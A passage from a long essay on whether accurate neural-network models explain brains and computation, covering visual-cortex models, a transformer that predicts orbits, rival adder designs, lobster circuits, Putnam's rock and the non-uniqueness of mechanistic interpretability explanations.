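The best-developed reply is Crook and Kästner's *Don't Fear the Bogeyman*. They grant that accurate models are often harder to understand than simple ones. But they argue that neuroscientists want to understand brains, and that the ease of understanding a model is a poor guide to how much they can learn from it about a brain.

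In one thought experiment, a system's behaviour depends on five factors. Bob's model adds up the first two. He understands it perfectly, but its predictions are poor. Alice's model includes all five, each with its own weight. She remembers the weights imperfectly and always leaves out the fifth factor, yet her predictions are better than Bob's.

This matters for more than accuracy, as an invented example shows. Suppose the true weights are 0.8, 0.9, 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and every factor is 10, so the correct result is 27. Bob gets 20, and Alice, on a good day, gets 26. If the third factor then doubles, the correct result rises by 7. Alice foresees this, but Bob expects no change because his model doesn't contain the third factor.

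The example shows that understanding a model differs from understanding a phenomenon, but it doesn't show that a trained network gives anyone Alice's advantage. Alice knows what her five terms stand for and roughly how much each one counts, while the builders of the recurrent decoder had no such list of terms.

Crook and Kästner know that somebody has to supply the list. They separate two obstacles to learning from a network. The first is that training doesn't provide an explanation of how the network works, and the second is that the explanation may be complicated once someone finds it. Reverse engineering can remove the first obstacle. Their best example is InceptionV1, a network that classifies images. Nick Cammarata, Chris Olah and colleagues studied the part of InceptionV1 that detects curves. That part has more than 50,000 adjustable numbers, but the researchers could describe its algorithm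 in a few sentences, and they tested the description by building a replacement by hand.

Research on monkeys suggests a connection between InceptionV1 and the brain, although the network was not meant as a brain model. Willeke and colleagues (2023) searched for the images that most excited neurons in V4, an intermediate visual area, and found groups of neurons that responded most strongly to eye-like shapes, fur, grids or curves. Many of these images closely resembled the ones that excite single units in InceptionV1. The researchers proposed using such networks to predict how V4 neurons respond to boundaries between colours, then testing the predictions in living animals.

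Chirimuuta is right about the decoders and encoding models as researchers used them, because an accurate network that nobody has analysed provides little beyond forecasts. Crook and Kästner are right that prediction and understanding don't trade off in principle, since a complicated model can be the starting point for a simple explanation. For example, Pugliese and colleagues reduced a simulation of thousands of neurons to three in their search for the fly's walking circuit. How often this will work on networks that predict brain activity is still unknown. The resemblance between V4 and InceptionV1 is a promising source of hypotheses, but it doesn't yet explain how V4 works.

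### Prediction as an aim of its own

Some researchers think psychologists and neuroscientists have cared too little about prediction. In *Choosing Prediction Over Explanation in Psychology* (2017), Tal Yarkoni and Jacob Westfall argued that psychologists' intricate theories about the causes of behaviour predicted it poorly. One reason is overfitting. A formula with ten adjustable numbers can fit ten people's scores perfectly and still be useless for the eleventh person, so a good fit to existing data is weak evidence that a model will predict new data. Yarkoni and Westfall recommended testing models on new data, as machine learning researchers do, and thought that more attention to prediction would eventually improve understanding too.

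Daniel Weiskopf's *The Predictive Turn in Neuroscience* (2022) treats predictive models as technological devices that help people make decisions. On this view, we should judge a model by whether it is good enough for its purpose. A decoder that lets someone move a robotic arm reliably has succeeded, even if nobody learns anything about the motor cortex from it. The Transmitter's *Can AI do neuroscience without understanding?* notes that the main American agencies for medical and scientific research spend more than $50 billion a year, about 250 times the budget of the national arts agency. It argues that the beauty of understanding is probably not why taxpayers pay this much. If predictions alone led to treatments for seizures, most people would probably be satisfied.

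But some practical purposes require causal knowledge. The Transmitter's *Trading places* gives the example of L-DOPA, a drug that relieves the symptoms of Parkinson's disease by raising dopamine levels in the brain. The drug can also cause headaches, so an algorithm might learn to predict from a patient's headaches that their Parkinson's symptoms will improve. If the patient takes a painkiller, the headache goes away but the improvement remains, and the prediction fails. A prediction based on the dopamine level would stay accurate under this intervention. The essay reports that many researchers in statistics and machine learning now think of causal explanation as prediction that stays accurate under interventions. It calls this necessary but not sufficient, because finding a mechanism also requires measuring and changing its parts.

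Bashivan, Kar and DiCarlo (2019) used a network to control neurons in monkeys as well as predict their activity. They matched units in a trained network to recording sites in V4, then had a computer design images to drive those sites in particular ways. Some images pushed a site beyond the highest activity it normally reached with natural pictures. Others were meant to activate one site while keeping its neighbours quiet. The researchers proposed that the ability to control a system is an important test of understanding it, though they accepted that there are others.

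Chirimuuta objects to redefining understanding as prediction and control. The simulated 6502 supports her objection, since people can predict and control it without knowing that it contains an adder. In *Using deep neural networks and similarity metrics to predict and control brain responses*, Grujičić and Illari similarly think that the monkey experiment is a real advance in prediction and control but doesn't settle what the parts of V4 contribute to recognizing objects.

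### Do networks that predict the visual system explain it?

The networks in Chirimuuta's two cases were tools for finding a function, and nobody claimed that their units corresponded to neurons. Other networks are meant to model the brain itself. The most successful of these are convolutional networks that recognize objects, which are used to model the ventral visual pathway. This pathway runs from the primary visual cortex (V1) through intermediate areas such as V4 to the inferior temporal cortex (IT), whose activity carries information about which objects are in view.

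Cao and Yamins (2021), in *Explanatory models in neuroscience*, argue that some of these networks give mechanistic explanations. They keep the 3M requirement and add two conditions. First, the model must be runnable, meaning that it can perform the task itself on new examples, from the same kind of input the animal gets. Second, researchers must match the model to a brain the way they would match one animal's brain to another's.

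The second condition is needed because no two monkeys have the same neurons. For areas such as V4 and IT, researchers usually try to reproduce each neuron in one animal as a weighted sum of neurons in the other. Cao and Yamins apply the same rule to a network:

n(x) ≈ a₁u₁(x) + a₂u₂(x) + … + a_M u_M(x)

Here n(x) is the neuron's response to image x, the u's are the responses of M units in one layer of the network, and the a's are fixed weights. Suppose one unit responds to three images with 10, 0 and 4, another with 0, 10 and 5, and the neuron with 5, 2 and 3. Weights of 0.5 and 0.2 fit all three of the neuron's responses. If a fourth image produces responses of 6 and 10 in the two units, the model predicts that the neuron will respond with 5, and the researchers can check whether it does.

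The results are impressive, especially since the networks learned to sort photographs into 1,000 categories without training on neural data. Early layers match V1 best, intermediate layers V4, and late layers IT. In IT, the networks explain about half of the variation in neurons' responses to different images, a correlation of about 0.7. One monkey's neurons predict another's with a correlation of only about 0.8, so even a perfect model could not be expected to reach 1. After allowing for this, Cao and Yamins put the explained variation at about 87 percent, although dividing 0.7 by 0.8 and squaring the result gives about 77 percent. Both figures are high, but Cao and Yamins accept that a complete mechanistic explanation would have to reach 100 percent and might need feedback connections, which these networks lack.

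Cao and Yamins's conditions for an explanation also exclude some accurate models. In one study, researchers trained a seven-layer network to reproduce the output of a detailed simulation of a single neuron. The network predicted the output well, but its layers did not correspond to anything inside the cell, so Cao and Yamins don't count it as an explanation.

In *Deep Problems with Neural Network Models of Human Vision* (2023), Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues reject the case for the visual networks. They compare networks with people in psychological experiments that change one feature at a time, rather than measuring how much of the variation a network predicts over a large set of images. In a standard example, which Crook and Kästner report, people shown a picture with the shape of a cat and the texture of an elephant's skin usually see a cat, but many networks classify it as an elephant.

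This is a serious objection, because shape and texture go together in most photographs. Cats normally have fur and elephants normally have wrinkled skin, so a network that uses texture can give the same answers as a person who uses shape. Its units might also predict neural responses well because of this correlation, just as a barometer predicts storms without causing them. Experiments that separate shape from texture can test which one the network uses, much as tampering with a barometer can test whether it affects the weather.

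A companion paper by Cao and Yamins gives a reason to expect a deeper resemblance. Their contravariance principle holds that the harder a task is, the fewer ways there are to do it, so two systems that both succeed at a hard task are likely to be alike. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) builds on this idea. But the cat with elephant skin suggests that sorting photographs is not hard enough to rule out solutions unlike ours.

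The matching method is also a problem because, as Grujičić and Illari point out, a weighted sum may use information that is present in the network but plays no part in how it recognizes objects. Different measures of similarity can also favour different mechanisms. Sexton and Love (2022) tried a more direct test by replacing the activity of a network's layer with activity recorded from a brain, to see whether the network could still classify the image. Even recordings from early visual areas supported the network's performance only when matched to a late layer. If early layers corresponded to those areas, these recordings should have worked best in early layers. This is evidence against the neat pairing of layers with areas, and it is harder to dismiss than another correlation because it comes from an intervention. *Only Brains Align with Brains* (2026) likewise argues that comparing patterns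 of alignment across regions exposes limits of these models.

Colaço, Poldrack, Craver and colleagues think the question in the title of their paper, *Do DNNs explain the visual system?*, is badly posed. They recommend specifying the phenomenon to be explained, which features of the model are supposed to match the brain, and how much explanatory information the model provides. A network might help explain why V4 neurons respond to certain patterns while giving a false account of how people tell cats from elephants. Specifying these things resolves only part of the dispute. Anyone who uses a network to explain human object recognition is claiming that people and the network recognize objects in a similar way, and the experiments on texture are evidence against that.

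### Models trained on large recordings

Researchers can also train a network directly on recordings, without first teaching it to recognize objects. The largest of these networks are called foundation models because researchers train them once on a lot of data and then adapt them to new uses. In *Foundation model of neural activity predicts response to new stimulus types* (2025), Wang, Fahey and colleagues trained one on activity from the visual cortex of several mice watching natural videos. With a little extra training, the model could predict the activity of neurons in new mice. It also predicted responses to artificial patterns unlike the videos, which is harder than predicting responses to more videos of the same kind.

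*Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields* shows how researchers can learn from such models without fully understanding them. The team showed mice 5,100 natural images while recording thousands of neurons in the primary visual cortex, and trained convolutional networks to predict the responses. They then used the networks to design different-looking images that should excite a particular neuron equally well, and showed these to the same mouse. For many neurons, one part of the image could change a good deal as long as it kept the same texture, but the other part had to stay fixed.

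The researchers then applied a foundation model to a mouse whose wiring other scientists had mapped. They found that neurons receiving a connection tended to tolerate more variation in the image than the neurons sending the connection. Anyone can understand this finding about mouse neurons without knowing how the network works. It supports Crook and Kästner's position better than the resemblance between V4 and InceptionV1 does, because the experimenters tested the designed images on the living cells. It does not explain how the connections produce the tolerance.

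Psychologists have tried the same approach with human choices. *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* introduced Centaur in 2025. Its developers further trained a language model on more than 10 million choices that over 60,000 people made in 160 experiments. They wanted a single model of the mind in place of many specialized theories. Prospect theory, for example, describes how people choose between risky options but not how they learn, plan or explore. Centaur predicted the choices of people outside its training data better than the specialized models did.

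Bowers and other critics replied that Centaur can match people's choices without sharing the limits of their minds. They found that it could recall as many as 256 digits in a test of short-term memory, whereas people usually manage about seven, a limit that a theory of memory should explain. Predicting people's choices in one set of experiments is therefore weak evidence that Centaur chooses the way people do, although the model may still be useful for trying out an experiment before recruiting volunteers.

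### The network that predicted orbits

Nobody knows the correct explanation of brains and minds, so it is hard to tell what an accurate model of them has missed. Planets, like the 6502, are a better test case because the correct explanation is already known. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) simulated 10 million solar systems, each with up to ten planets obeying Newton's laws. They trained a transformer, the type of network used in language models, to predict each planet's next position. The transformer had 109 million adjustable numbers, and its predictions for new solar systems accounted for more than 99.99 percent of the variation in the planets' positions.

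Newton's law of gravitation gives the force between a planet and its sun:

F = G m₁m₂/r²

Here m₁ and m₂ are the two masses, r is the distance between them, and G is a constant. To test whether the network had learned anything like this law, Vafa and colleagues briefly trained it to predict forces. They gave it 1 percent of the true forces in our solar system, and it predicted the rest poorly. A very simple method did well with the same examples when it was also given the planets' true masses, positions and velocities, so there were enough examples to learn from.

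They repeated the test on thousands of other solar systems and had a computer search for the formula that best described the network's answers. A planet's orbit around a much heavier sun hardly depends on the planet's own mass, so the strength of the force can't be worked out from positions alone. To allow for this, they also supplied two true values from each system in the test. The search still found a different formula for each of five samples. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁)), which doesn't contain the distance. If it were correct, moving a planet away from its sun would not weaken the pull. The same search recovered Newton's law from the answers of a method that was given the true masses, positions and velocities.

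Vafa and colleagues used the board game Othello to study what such networks learn instead. They took networks that could predict legal moves and trained them to reconstruct the board. The reconstructed boards often contained mistakes but still allowed exactly the right set of next moves. The networks had apparently learned little more about the board than they needed to predict legal moves.

The orbit result doesn't mean that transformers can't represent forces. Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced part of the failure to how the first network received its data. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins, and the network had to learn from scratch which bins were next to each other. Liu and colleagues used ordinary coordinates and added noise during training so that the network learned to recover from small errors. They then varied how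 many past positions they gave the network.

Two positions are enough to predict the next one if you know the pull of the sun. For a short time step Δt,

r_next ≈ 2r_now − r_before − (GM r_now/|r_now|³) Δt²

where r is now the planet's position measured from the sun and M is the sun's mass. The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line at the same speed, and the last bends its path towards the sun. A network that sees only two positions therefore has to calculate something equivalent to the pull. If it can see a hundred positions, it can fit an ellipse to them and continue along the curve, much as Kepler might have done.

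Liu and colleagues tested how well a weighted sum of the network's internal activity could reproduce the force or the dimensions of the ellipse. A score of 1 would be perfect:

| Past positions available | Force | Dimensions of the ellipse | Accuracy of long forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | about 0.9 | Lower |
| 100 | about 0.9 | 0.998 | Higher |

The network that represented the force best was worse at forecasting. Small errors in the last two positions disturb a calculation of the force more than they disturb an ellipse fitted to a hundred positions, so anyone who chose between the networks by accuracy alone would have picked the one that fits ellipses. But the network that represents the force would do better after an intervention, such as a collision that knocked the planet onto a new path, because the old ellipse would no longer apply while the sun's pull at any given distance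 would be the same as before.

The result warrants caution for two reasons. A weighted sum can recover information that the network doesn't use, the same difficulty Grujičić and Illari raise about brains. The task was also easier than the original, because every simulated sun had the same strength and the force depended only on the planet's position.

The Transmitter warns that a transformer trained on recordings from the motor cortex could likewise predict firing rates very well without revealing what the circuit computes. The method that worked for planets will be hard to apply here. Liu and colleagues knew that Newton's law requires only two positions, so they limited the network to two, and they knew to look for a force. Nobody knows how much of its past a motor cortex circuit depends on, or which quantities to look for in a network that predicts its activity.

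## Can different explanations fit the same circuit?

Two networks can predict the same orbit in different ways, one by calculating a force and the other by fitting an ellipse. Similarly, engineers have designed several kinds of adder that all give the same sums. Someone studying such a circuit may find that two explanations fit everything observed so far. A further experiment would sometimes show which is right, but in some cases no experiment could.

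### Two adders

The adder described so far is a ripple-carry adder, in which each column waits for the carry from the column before. A carry-lookahead adder saves time by working out every carry directly from the two numbers. Let g_i mean that both bits in column i are 1, so that the column always produces a carry. Let p_i mean that at least one of them is 1, so that the column passes on any carry it receives. If c_i is the carry into column i, the carry into the next column is:

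c_{i+1} = g_i or (p_i and c_i)

A ripple-carry adder applies this rule one column at a time. To design a lookahead adder, engineers substitute the rule into itself until only the bits of the two numbers are left. If no carry enters the lowest column, the carry into column 4 is:

c₄ = g₃ or (p₃ and g₂) or (p₃ and p₂ and g₁) or (p₃ and p₂ and p₁ and g₀)

In other words, some column produced a carry and every column after it passed the carry on.

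The two adders give the same sum for all 65,536 pairs of bytes. Recording the carries after they have settled doesn't distinguish them either. The carry into each column equals A xor B xor sum, so two adders that give the same sums must also have the same carries.

Ripple-carry and lookahead adders differ before the carries settle. In idealized versions of the two, the ripple-carry adder's output for 15 + 1 goes through 14, 12, 8 and 0 before reaching 16, while the lookahead adder's output goes straight from 14 to 16 because all the carries arrive together. The clock hides this difference from programmers. An engineer with a fast enough probe could see the output go straight from 14 to 16 and rule out the ripple-carry design, but this would not prove that the adder uses lookahead, since there are other ways to speed up a carry.

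Interventions are more informative. Suppose an experimenter holds the carry into column 4 at 0:

| Sum | Ripple-carry adder | Lookahead adder |
|---|---|---|
| 7 + 1 | 8 | 8 |
| 15 + 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 31 + 1 | 16 | 48 |

For 31 + 1, column 4 should receive a carry and pass one on to column 5. If the carry into column 4 is missing, the ripple-carry adder gets both columns wrong, because column 5 depends on the carry from column 4. The lookahead adder computes column 5's carry from the original bits, so only column 4 is wrong.

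Even this test can mislead. Engineers often build lookahead adders from blocks of four columns, with an ordinary carry from one block to the next. An adder like this also gives 16 for 31 + 1, because the carry into column 4 is the one that links its blocks. To distinguish it from a ripple-carry adder, the experimenter has to intervene inside a block. With the carry into column 2 held at 0, 15 + 1 gives 12 in the ripple-carry adder and 20 in the block adder. The right intervention distinguishes the two designs, but it is hard to choose without first thinking of the rival design.

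### Many settings for one rhythm

In crabs and lobsters, a small group of neurons called the stomatogastric ganglion produces a rhythm that helps move the stomach. Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004) investigated how precisely the properties of these neurons must be set for the rhythm to work. They simulated a simplified circuit of three neurons, a pacemaker and two followers, connected by seven inhibitory synapses. The pacemaker fires a burst of spikes that silences the followers. When the inhibition ends, the followers rebound and fire bursts, one slightly before the other.

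The researchers used five versions of the pacemaker, five of one follower and six of the other, which makes 150 combinations of neurons. They gave each synapse five or six strengths, ranging from no connection to one that almost completely controls the receiving cell. They simulated all 135,000 combinations of strengths with every combination of neurons.

| Circuits | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
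| Simulated | 20,250,000 | 100% |
| Produced the three bursts in the right order | 4,047,375 | 20% |
| Also matched real lobsters on 15 measures | 452,516 | 2.2% |

A circuit matched real lobsters if it came within two standard deviations of the average in recordings from 99 animals, on measures such as burst length and the gaps between bursts. All 150 combinations of neurons could do this. Six of the seven synapses could have any strength from zero to the maximum, so some successful circuits lacked one or another of them. The seventh, from the earlier follower to the later one, was nearly always weak, as it is in real animals.

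Prinz and colleagues also tried stricter criteria. They chose three successful circuits, one fast, one medium and one slow, and looked for others within 10 percent of each on all 15 measures. They found 534, 633 and 207 respectively, and most of the synapses still varied in strength over their full range.

Almost 98 percent of the circuits failed to match the animals, so the settings clearly matter, but only in combination. The 452,516 successful circuits can share one reasonable explanation of how they produce the rhythm: the pacemaker silences the followers, which then rebound in turn. But the rhythm alone can't show which of these many settings a particular lobster has, so it isn't enough to explain that lobster's circuit in terms of the strength of each synapse.

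Nowotny and Rabinovich, in *Models Wagging the Dog*, questioned whether a database of models can show how real circuits are built. There is some evidence from animals, however. Marder (2018), in *Differential resilience to perturbation of circuits with similar performance*, reports that many of the relevant properties vary two- to sixfold in experiments. Her group also exposed the crab's rhythm to changes in temperature, acidity and potassium. All the animals coped well with large changes, but extreme changes disrupted the rhythm and revealed differences between individuals, much as a stuck carry can reveal differences between adders.

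Researchers can also report every setting that fits, instead of picking one. *Training deep neural density estimators to identify mechanistic models of neural dynamics* describes a method for doing this and applies it to 31 properties of the crab's circuit. With the whole set, researchers can study how a change in one property can compensate for a change in another, which they can't do with a single well-fitting model.

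### One gate with two names

With the two adders, an experimenter can discover which mechanism is there. It is also possible to agree completely about the mechanism and still describe its computation in two ways. Consider a gate whose output is high only when both inputs are high:

| Inputs | Output | Reading with high as 1 | Reading with high as 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| low, low | low | 0, 0 gives 0 | 1, 1 gives 1 |
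| low, high | low | 0, 1 gives 0 | 1, 0 gives 1 |
| high, low | low | 1, 0 gives 0 | 0, 1 gives 1 |
| high, high | high | 1, 1 gives 1 | 0, 0 gives 0 |

This circuit is an AND gate if high voltage represents 1. If high voltage represents 0 instead, it is an OR gate, whose output is 1 when at least one input is 1. Both descriptions predict the same voltages, so no intervention could favour one over the other.

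Some computations stay the same when the labels 0 and 1 are swapped. If you flip all three inputs of a one-bit adder, both of its outputs flip too, so the same two formulas describe it under either labeling. In an eight-bit adder, the voltages that meant 15 + 1 = 16 now mean 240 + 254 with an extra 1 carried into the lowest column, which gives 239 and a carry out of the highest column. The circuit is still an adder, although its AND gates have become OR gates.

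In *How Computation Explains*, Richmond treats labelling a high current 1 and a low current 0 as an abstraction that engineers choose because it makes the wire's behaviour predictable and easy to build on. The opposite labels would work just as well. We have to look beyond the gate to decide which numbers a byte represents, for example at where the game draws a character when the byte changes.

### Does a rock compute?

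Perhaps we can relabel any physical object the way we can relabel a gate. In 1988 Hilary Putnam argued that every ordinary physical object carries out every computation of a certain broad kind, and in 1992 John Searle made a similar claim about a brick wall. If they were right, saying that the 6502 adds would be uninformative, because the same would be true of a rock.

Chalmers (1996) sets out Putnam's argument in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* A finite-state automaton is an abstract machine that moves between a limited number of states according to fixed rules. Putnam's example alternates between states A and B.

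1. Over seven steps, the automaton goes through the sequence ABABABA.
2. A rock is never in exactly the same total physical state twice, partly because radiation and gravity from its surroundings keep affecting it.
3. Starting at 12:00, group all the physical states the rock passes through in the first minute as s₁, those in the second minute as s₂, and so on up to s₇.
4. Let A stand for "s₁, s₃, s₅ or s₇" and B for "s₂, s₄ or s₆".

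Between 12:00 and 12:07 the rock then goes through ABABABA, just as the automaton does. The same method works for any sequence. To make a rock add 15 and 1, you could match its states in three successive seconds with 15, 1 and 16.

Chalmers replies that a mapping must hold for what would have happened under other conditions, as well as for what did happen. Whenever the object is in a state that stands for A, it must reliably move to one that stands for B. If the weather had changed at 12:03, the rock might have ended up in a state that the mapping doesn't cover. The mapping must also include steps that the automaton could have taken but didn't. A real adder that gets 16 from 15 and 1 would have produced 7 if its inputs had been 5 and 2, but nothing in the rock corresponds to that second sum.

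The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computation in Physical Systems* gives a similar example, in which a rock warms in the morning sun. If its successive temperatures stand for 0, 1, 0 and 1, the rock seems to alternate between 0 and 1. But a rock at the same temperature in the evening would cool instead, and the sun changes the temperature, not the rock's previous state.

Chalmers found that his reply was not enough. Suppose an object contains a clock, which moves through a series of states whatever happens around it, and a dial, which stays wherever someone sets it. With the dial at 1, let the clock's states stand for one run of the automaton. With the dial at 2, let them stand for a run from another starting state, and so on until the runs include every state of the automaton. Every step in this mapping is reliable, including the steps that would have occurred at other dial settings.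 So any object with a clock and a dial carries out every automaton that takes no input.

To exclude such cases, Chalmers also requires a computation's components to correspond to separate physical parts, with the right causal relations between them. An adder meets this condition because its bits and carries are on different wires, and changing one wire affects the others according to the formulas. A clock and a dial have no parts that depend on each other in this way.

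According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Neal Anderson and Gualtiero Piccinini proposed another restriction in 2024, that a physical state shouldn't contain more information about the course of the computation than the computational state it stands for. The warming rock doesn't meet this restriction because its temperature shows whether it has reached the first 1 or the second, whereas the automaton's state is 1 both times.

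Chalmers's conditions are a good answer to Putnam, but they don't determine whether the circuit computes AND or OR, because swapping the labels leaves every causal relation in place. Shagrir (2012), in *Computation, implementation, cognition*, argues more generally that theories designed to rule out the claim that everything computes everything still allow one system to carry out several computations at once.

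### Counting the explanations that fit

Researchers can check how much the causal conditions narrow the choice of explanation in networks small enough to search completely. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network to compute XOR, the function of the stair lamp. The network had two inputs, two layers of three neurons each and one output. They then tested two ways of explaining how it worked.

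One way is to find a working part of the network and then interpret it. The researchers listed every possible sub-network, ran each one on its own, and kept the 85 that still computed XOR perfectly. They then looked for ways to read each neuron as a logic gate, consistent with the readings of the neurons that feed into it. The sub-networks had an average of 535.8 such readings each, or about 45,500 in total. The researchers didn't count readings that only exchange 0 and 1, which they considered trivial.

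The alternative is to propose an algorithm and then look for it in the network. XOR can be written as "A or B, but not both" or as "A without B, or B without A", and Méloux and colleagues counted 56 such formulas with up to three layers of gates. They tested two formulas on this network for causal abstraction by swapping neurons' activity between runs. Both passed perfectly, and together they fitted the network in 159 ways, each assigning the formula's steps to neurons differently.

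As the researchers widened each layer from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 under the first approach and from 8 to 3,700 under the second. No network had only one explanation under the first approach, and fewer than 2 percent did under the second. The number of explanations fell when the researchers trained a network to compute several functions at once, but the decline levelled off after four functions.

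These counts probably overstate the number of real rivals. A working sub-network may still work if you add a useless connection, and the larger version would count as a new explanation. If a network has two redundant routes to the answer, two explanations may both be true. The tests are also weaker than Chalmers's conditions in one respect, because running a sub-network alone shows what it can do but not whether the full network relies on it. Méloux and colleagues suggest requiring researchers to show that the parts they leave out make no causal difference. But redundancy doesn't explain all the rivals, because the neurons in a single sub-network often had hundreds of consistent interpretations.

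Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, investigated the mapping itself. To test whether a network follows an algorithm, researchers have to decide which patterns of activity stand for which of the algorithm's variables. They may match each variable with particular neurons, or with weighted sums of neurons. Nothing in the basic definition of causal abstraction requires such simple mappings, so Sutter and colleagues considered what happens without any restriction. They proved that any algorithm for a task then fits any network, given five assumptions:

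1. The possible inputs can be listed one by one, as sentences can.
2. In every layer, different inputs always produce different activity.
3. In every layer, some pattern of activity leads to each possible output.
4. The network has room for the algorithm's steps in the right order.
5. The network performs the task correctly.

The result depends mostly on the second and third assumptions. Because the activity in each layer identifies the input, an unrestricted mapping can assign that activity whatever value the algorithm would have had for that input. When an experimenter changes this value, the mapping can convert the new value into activity that leads to the output the algorithm requires. As with Putnam's rock, whoever constructs the mapping supplies the computation. Unlike Putnam's mapping, this one passes tests that involve swapping values between runs.

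A mapping that exists in theory may be impossible to find in practice, so Sutter and colleagues tried to find mappings by training them. In one task, a network saw two pairs of items and had to distinguish cases where both pairs or neither matched from cases where only one did. With mappings based on weighted sums, algorithms that compare the items within each pair fitted poorly in the network's third layer. When the researchers used a second network as the mapping, the algorithms fitted almost perfectly in every layer. The algorithms reached over 80 percent accuracy even when mapped onto an untrained network.

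They also tested language models on completing sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the answer is Juana. The proposed algorithm checks the order of the names and then chooses the right one. With a flexible enough mapping, it fitted untrained models of every size perfectly, even though those models could not do the task.

An algorithm that begins by copying the first item never did better than chance on the matching task, which Sutter and colleagues attribute to the limited capacity of their mapping. The mappings for the language models also failed on names that had not appeared in their training. So any algorithm fits any network if the mapping is unrestricted and the five assumptions hold, but not with every mapping that researchers can train. The result is still a serious problem for anyone who treats a successful swap as sufficient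 evidence for an algorithm. The proof does not apply to mappings restricted to weighted sums, but researchers who use them need a reason to think that the network stores information that way.

### Choosing between explanations

*Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) starts from a case in which two groups studied how a network performed the same task and described incompatible mechanisms, although each explanation seemed valid. Ayonrinde and Jaburi draw on the philosophy of science to list features that make an explanation more likely to be true. They require an explanation to describe causes and be testable, and then compare explanations on features such as simplicity and success with new data.

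Simplicity is hard to define. You could count the things an explanation mentions, or measure the length of its description or of the shortest program that could generate it. These measures can favour different explanations. Ayonrinde and Jaburi report that one method of breaking a network's activity into features stopped splitting features unnecessarily when description length replaced the number of active features as the measure of simplicity. They consider the right definition of simplicity for neural networks an open question.

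Even with a good definition of simplicity, the simplest explanation could be wrong. "The same column eight times" is a shorter description than a lookahead adder needs, and it fits every sum, but it is false if the chip has a lookahead adder. Simplicity also can't decide between AND and OR, which are equally simple. Méloux and colleagues found that simplicity could not single out one explanation of their small networks, and they doubt that having one fewer neuron in an explanation is a good reason to reject an entirely different one.

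The physicist David Deutsch makes a related argument that a good explanation is hard to vary. If you can easily adjust an explanation to fit results that would have contradicted it, its success means little. Putnam's mapping is easy to vary, because you can regroup the rock's states to fit any sequence. Ayonrinde and Jaburi express Deutsch's idea as a score, log(accuracy) − complexity, and call an explanation hard to vary if no small change improves the score. But the score includes a measure of complexity, so the difficulty of defining simplicity remains.

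We can also combine simplicity and accuracy by asking how much an explanation shortens a proof. If you don't understand a circuit that adds two bytes, you could prove that it works by testing all 65,536 pairs of bytes. If you know that it is a chain of eight identical one-bit adders, you need to check only the eight possible inputs to one adder and the connections between adders. Ayonrinde and Jaburi favour a method of this kind, called compact proofs, for evaluating explanations of networks. A true explanation should allow a short proof that guarantees nearly all of the network's actual accuracy. Nobody yet knows how to get useful guarantees for much larger networks, and the method can't help you choose between two explanations that lead to equally good proofs.

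Testing rival explanations under new conditions is often the most effective way to choose between them. New names exposed the language-model mappings, and extreme temperatures revealed differences between crabs. But the explanations must predict different results under the new conditions. The two adders would give the same answers to a million new sums, but could differ on one sum with a stuck carry. An explanation's success on several tasks is also informative. Ayonrinde and Jaburi value explanations that use the same parts to account for many behaviours, and Méloux and colleagues found fewer possible explanations for networks that had to compute more functions.

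Another requirement is that the steps of an explanation match what happens inside the system. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) calls this explanatory faithfulness and distinguishes it from only producing the same outputs. Like the 3M requirement, it can distinguish the two adders, since only one has gates that calculate the carry into column 5 from the original bits. For a trained network, however, someone has to decide which activity corresponds to each step, and Sutter and colleagues' proof shows how much the match depends on that decision.

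In *An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience*, Vilas, Adolfi and colleagues (2024) recommend letting the operations and the physical parts constrain each other. Speech researchers, for example, had long suspected that the brain must divide sound into segments, which led them to study rhythms in large groups of neurons instead of the connections between individual cells. Matching in both directions rules out many arbitrary mappings. But if researchers can revise both the list of operations and the division into parts, they may still find more than one good match.

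The remaining criterion is usefulness. Richmond values computational explanations for the models they help scientists build, and compares them to modelling traffic as a fluid, which doesn't require anyone to believe that traffic is one. But what scientists already know about causes limits which mappings are useful. If a neuroscientist matches a term in a model of memory with the strength of certain synapses, her colleagues can object that those synapses play no part in memory.

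The choice between AND and OR probably depends only on usefulness. Either label is correct as long as everyone uses it consistently, and an engineer can choose whichever makes the rest of the circuit easier to follow. Méloux and colleagues mention a similar case from physics. The Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of mechanics start from different quantities but give the same predictions, and physicists use whichever suits the problem.

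The two adders are different, because one description of the wiring is false. A programmer can work with either, since both give the right sums. An engineer speeding up the clock needs to know how long the carries take, and one repairing a broken carry needs to know which columns depend on it. Méloux and colleagues note that some researchers are content with explanations that let them predict and control a network. This is reasonable for a specific purpose, but an explanation that has been useful so far can still be wrong about what the next fault will do.
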